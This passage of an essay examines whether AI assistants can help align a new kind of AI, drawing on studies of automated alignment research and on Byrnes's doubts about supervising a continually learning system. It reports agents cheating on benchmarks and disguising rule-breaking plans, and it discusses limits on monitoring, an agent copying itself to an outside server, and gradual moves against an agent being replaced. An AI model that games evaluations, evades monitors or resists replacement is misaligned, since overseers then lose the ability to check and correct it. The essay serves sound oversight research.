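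The search itself depends less on LLMs. It needs a system to train, benchmarks and enough time to try many methods. Five agents in parallel can make 150 attempts in 30 rounds, which would take 15 hours if each attempt took half an hour, but 30 weeks if each took a week. The search would also have less published research to draw on. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once. Claude had presumably learned about sycophancy in its own training, so the loss could be larger on an unfamiliar kind of system.

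The study includes one test of an AI helping to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score in Petri's audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But both models are LLMs from the same company and score almost equally on a general index of capability, so this is a much smaller step than moving to a different kind of AI.

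Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but a few agents disguised plans that broke the rules. None of these attempts became a method the study reported. The researchers warn that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that the approach works only for failures somebody can already measure. If a new kind of AI had a failure unique to it, a person or an AI assistant would first have to notice it and work out how to test for it.

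### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to review what the agents wrote. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about how a model that works on tables of data could detect a change in the kind of data.

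The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken software and run hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They were much worse at deciding what to investigate. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither used half of its budget for the model. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

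One of the errors would be especially dangerous in alignment research. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". An assistant could make the same mistake by trying a few tests for deception on a new AI, finding nothing, and reporting that the AI was honest.

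The reviews are also modest evidence that the skill of spotting misleading results doesn't depend on the method. Personas and tables have little in common, but both reviewers criticised poorly motivated experiments, as a good scientist in another field might have done. But they had worked on their questions for months, which helped them judge the answers, and nobody will have that experience when a new kind of system first appears.

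Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the versions they read. The limits may also be temporary, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

### Research that is convincing but wrong

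*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI assistants could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if the assistants weren't trying to deceive anyone. Training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Assistants may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an assistant might put "scheming test" in a file name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

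Many studies can also share one mistake. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and they all miss the flaw when it is false, that chance is at least 1 in 20, even though each study could still have a 10% chance of missing it. For a new kind of AI, the assumption might be that a test designed for LLMs still measures the same thing. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI researchers with the same weights and training are likely to make related errors, so running more copies of one assistant may add little protection.

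In a LessWrong discussion, an alignment researcher applied this worry to changes of method, arguing that assistants might produce research that looks good to the people using them but fails on later systems. The researcher concluded that people must first understand for themselves what will generalise, or they won't recognise it in an assistant's work. Someone else replied that people could decide whether to hand over all remaining research to an AI by examining its judgment on other subjects, without checking whether each result would generalise. The researcher answered that making such a handover safe already requires solving the hardest parts of alignment, including how to keep the AI's own successors aligned.

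The sceptic has the better argument about handing everything over to AI assistants, since an assistant with good judgment on subjects people can check may not have it on those they can't. But the team could give assistants much smaller tasks, such as planting a known fault in a new system and counting how often a test finds it. People can inspect both the fault and the count. They would still have to judge whether naturally arising faults would look the same, and an assistant's answer to that question would be much harder to check.

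### Supervising a system that keeps learning

Byrnes doubts that amplified oversight would work on the new system. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says LLMs are trustworthy enough to supervise it but not capable enough to make a huge difference. He also doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AI trustworthy, so he sees no brain-like supervisor to start from. LLMs have become much more capable since he wrote this in 2025, but the attack on Hugging Face has made it harder to assume they are trustworthy.

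Byrnes also thinks that occasional checks won't work on a system that learns continually. Suppose the supervised AI has spent six months developing a start-up. Its decisions depend on everything it has learned about that business, so a supervisor can't judge one in isolation. He concludes that checking 0.1% of the decisions is hardly easier than repeating the whole project up to that point.

A simple model makes the claim more precise. Suppose a supervisor can judge a decision only after working through all the earlier ones. If it checks $k$ decisions at random, it has to work through the project as far as the latest of them, which on average is about

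$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

of the way to the end. A single check therefore takes about half as much work as the whole project. If there are 10,000 decisions, checking 0.1% of them means ten checks, and the supervisor has to work through about 91% of the project.

This result depends on how much background each check needs. A supervisor could follow the project from the beginning, and reading about a decision may take much less work than making it. If it took 5% as much work, following the entire project would take 5% of the work of repeating it. Some misconduct also takes little background to detect. A monitor can notice that an agent is copying itself to an outside server without understanding the company's strategy. The objection is more convincing for gradual harm, such as a strategy that slowly makes the company's owners unable to replace the agent.

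Following the project closely could also change the supervisor's own goals. Byrnes argues that this may happen because a supervisor has to learn the new ideas and options that the stronger AI discovers. An LLM with frozen weights has some protection, because the team can start a fresh copy for each check. But a fresh copy has to get the necessary background from its context, and six months of work might not fit. The team might then have to choose between a supervisor whose goals stay the same and one that can keep up with the project.

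### Assistants could bring the shift forward

Better assistants would also help the people who are trying to replace LLMs. Hua considers this mostly the familiar concern that alignment research can speed up the development of AI, and doesn't think a change of method adds much to it. Suppose assistants make research on the new method $a$ times as fast and alignment research $b$ times as fast. The new method then arrives in $1/a$ of the time, and the amount of alignment research that people finish beforehand changes by a factor of

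$$\frac{b}{a}.$$

If $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, people finish only 75% as much alignment research as they would have without assistants.

There is some reason to fear that $a$ will be larger. In the 2026 studies, agents did best when a computer could score each attempt, and Chen and colleagues note that such feedback is easier to get for capability than for alignment. AI companies already use LLMs in this work. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in OpenAI's 81-page document about the model.

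But if Byrnes is right that the new method depends on an undiscovered idea about learning, easy scoring may not help much in finding it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up too early on this sort of open question. Assistants might therefore be more helpful for rerunning old safety tests quickly than for speeding up the discovery of the new method.

That advantage could disappear once the new method works, because its developers would then have a system to improve and scores to measure its progress. Alignment researchers could use the same assistants, but some of their experiments would take a long time however fast the assistants were. If it takes six months of observation to see whether an agent's goals change as it learns, researchers could run at most four such experiments one after another in the two years that Byrnes allows.
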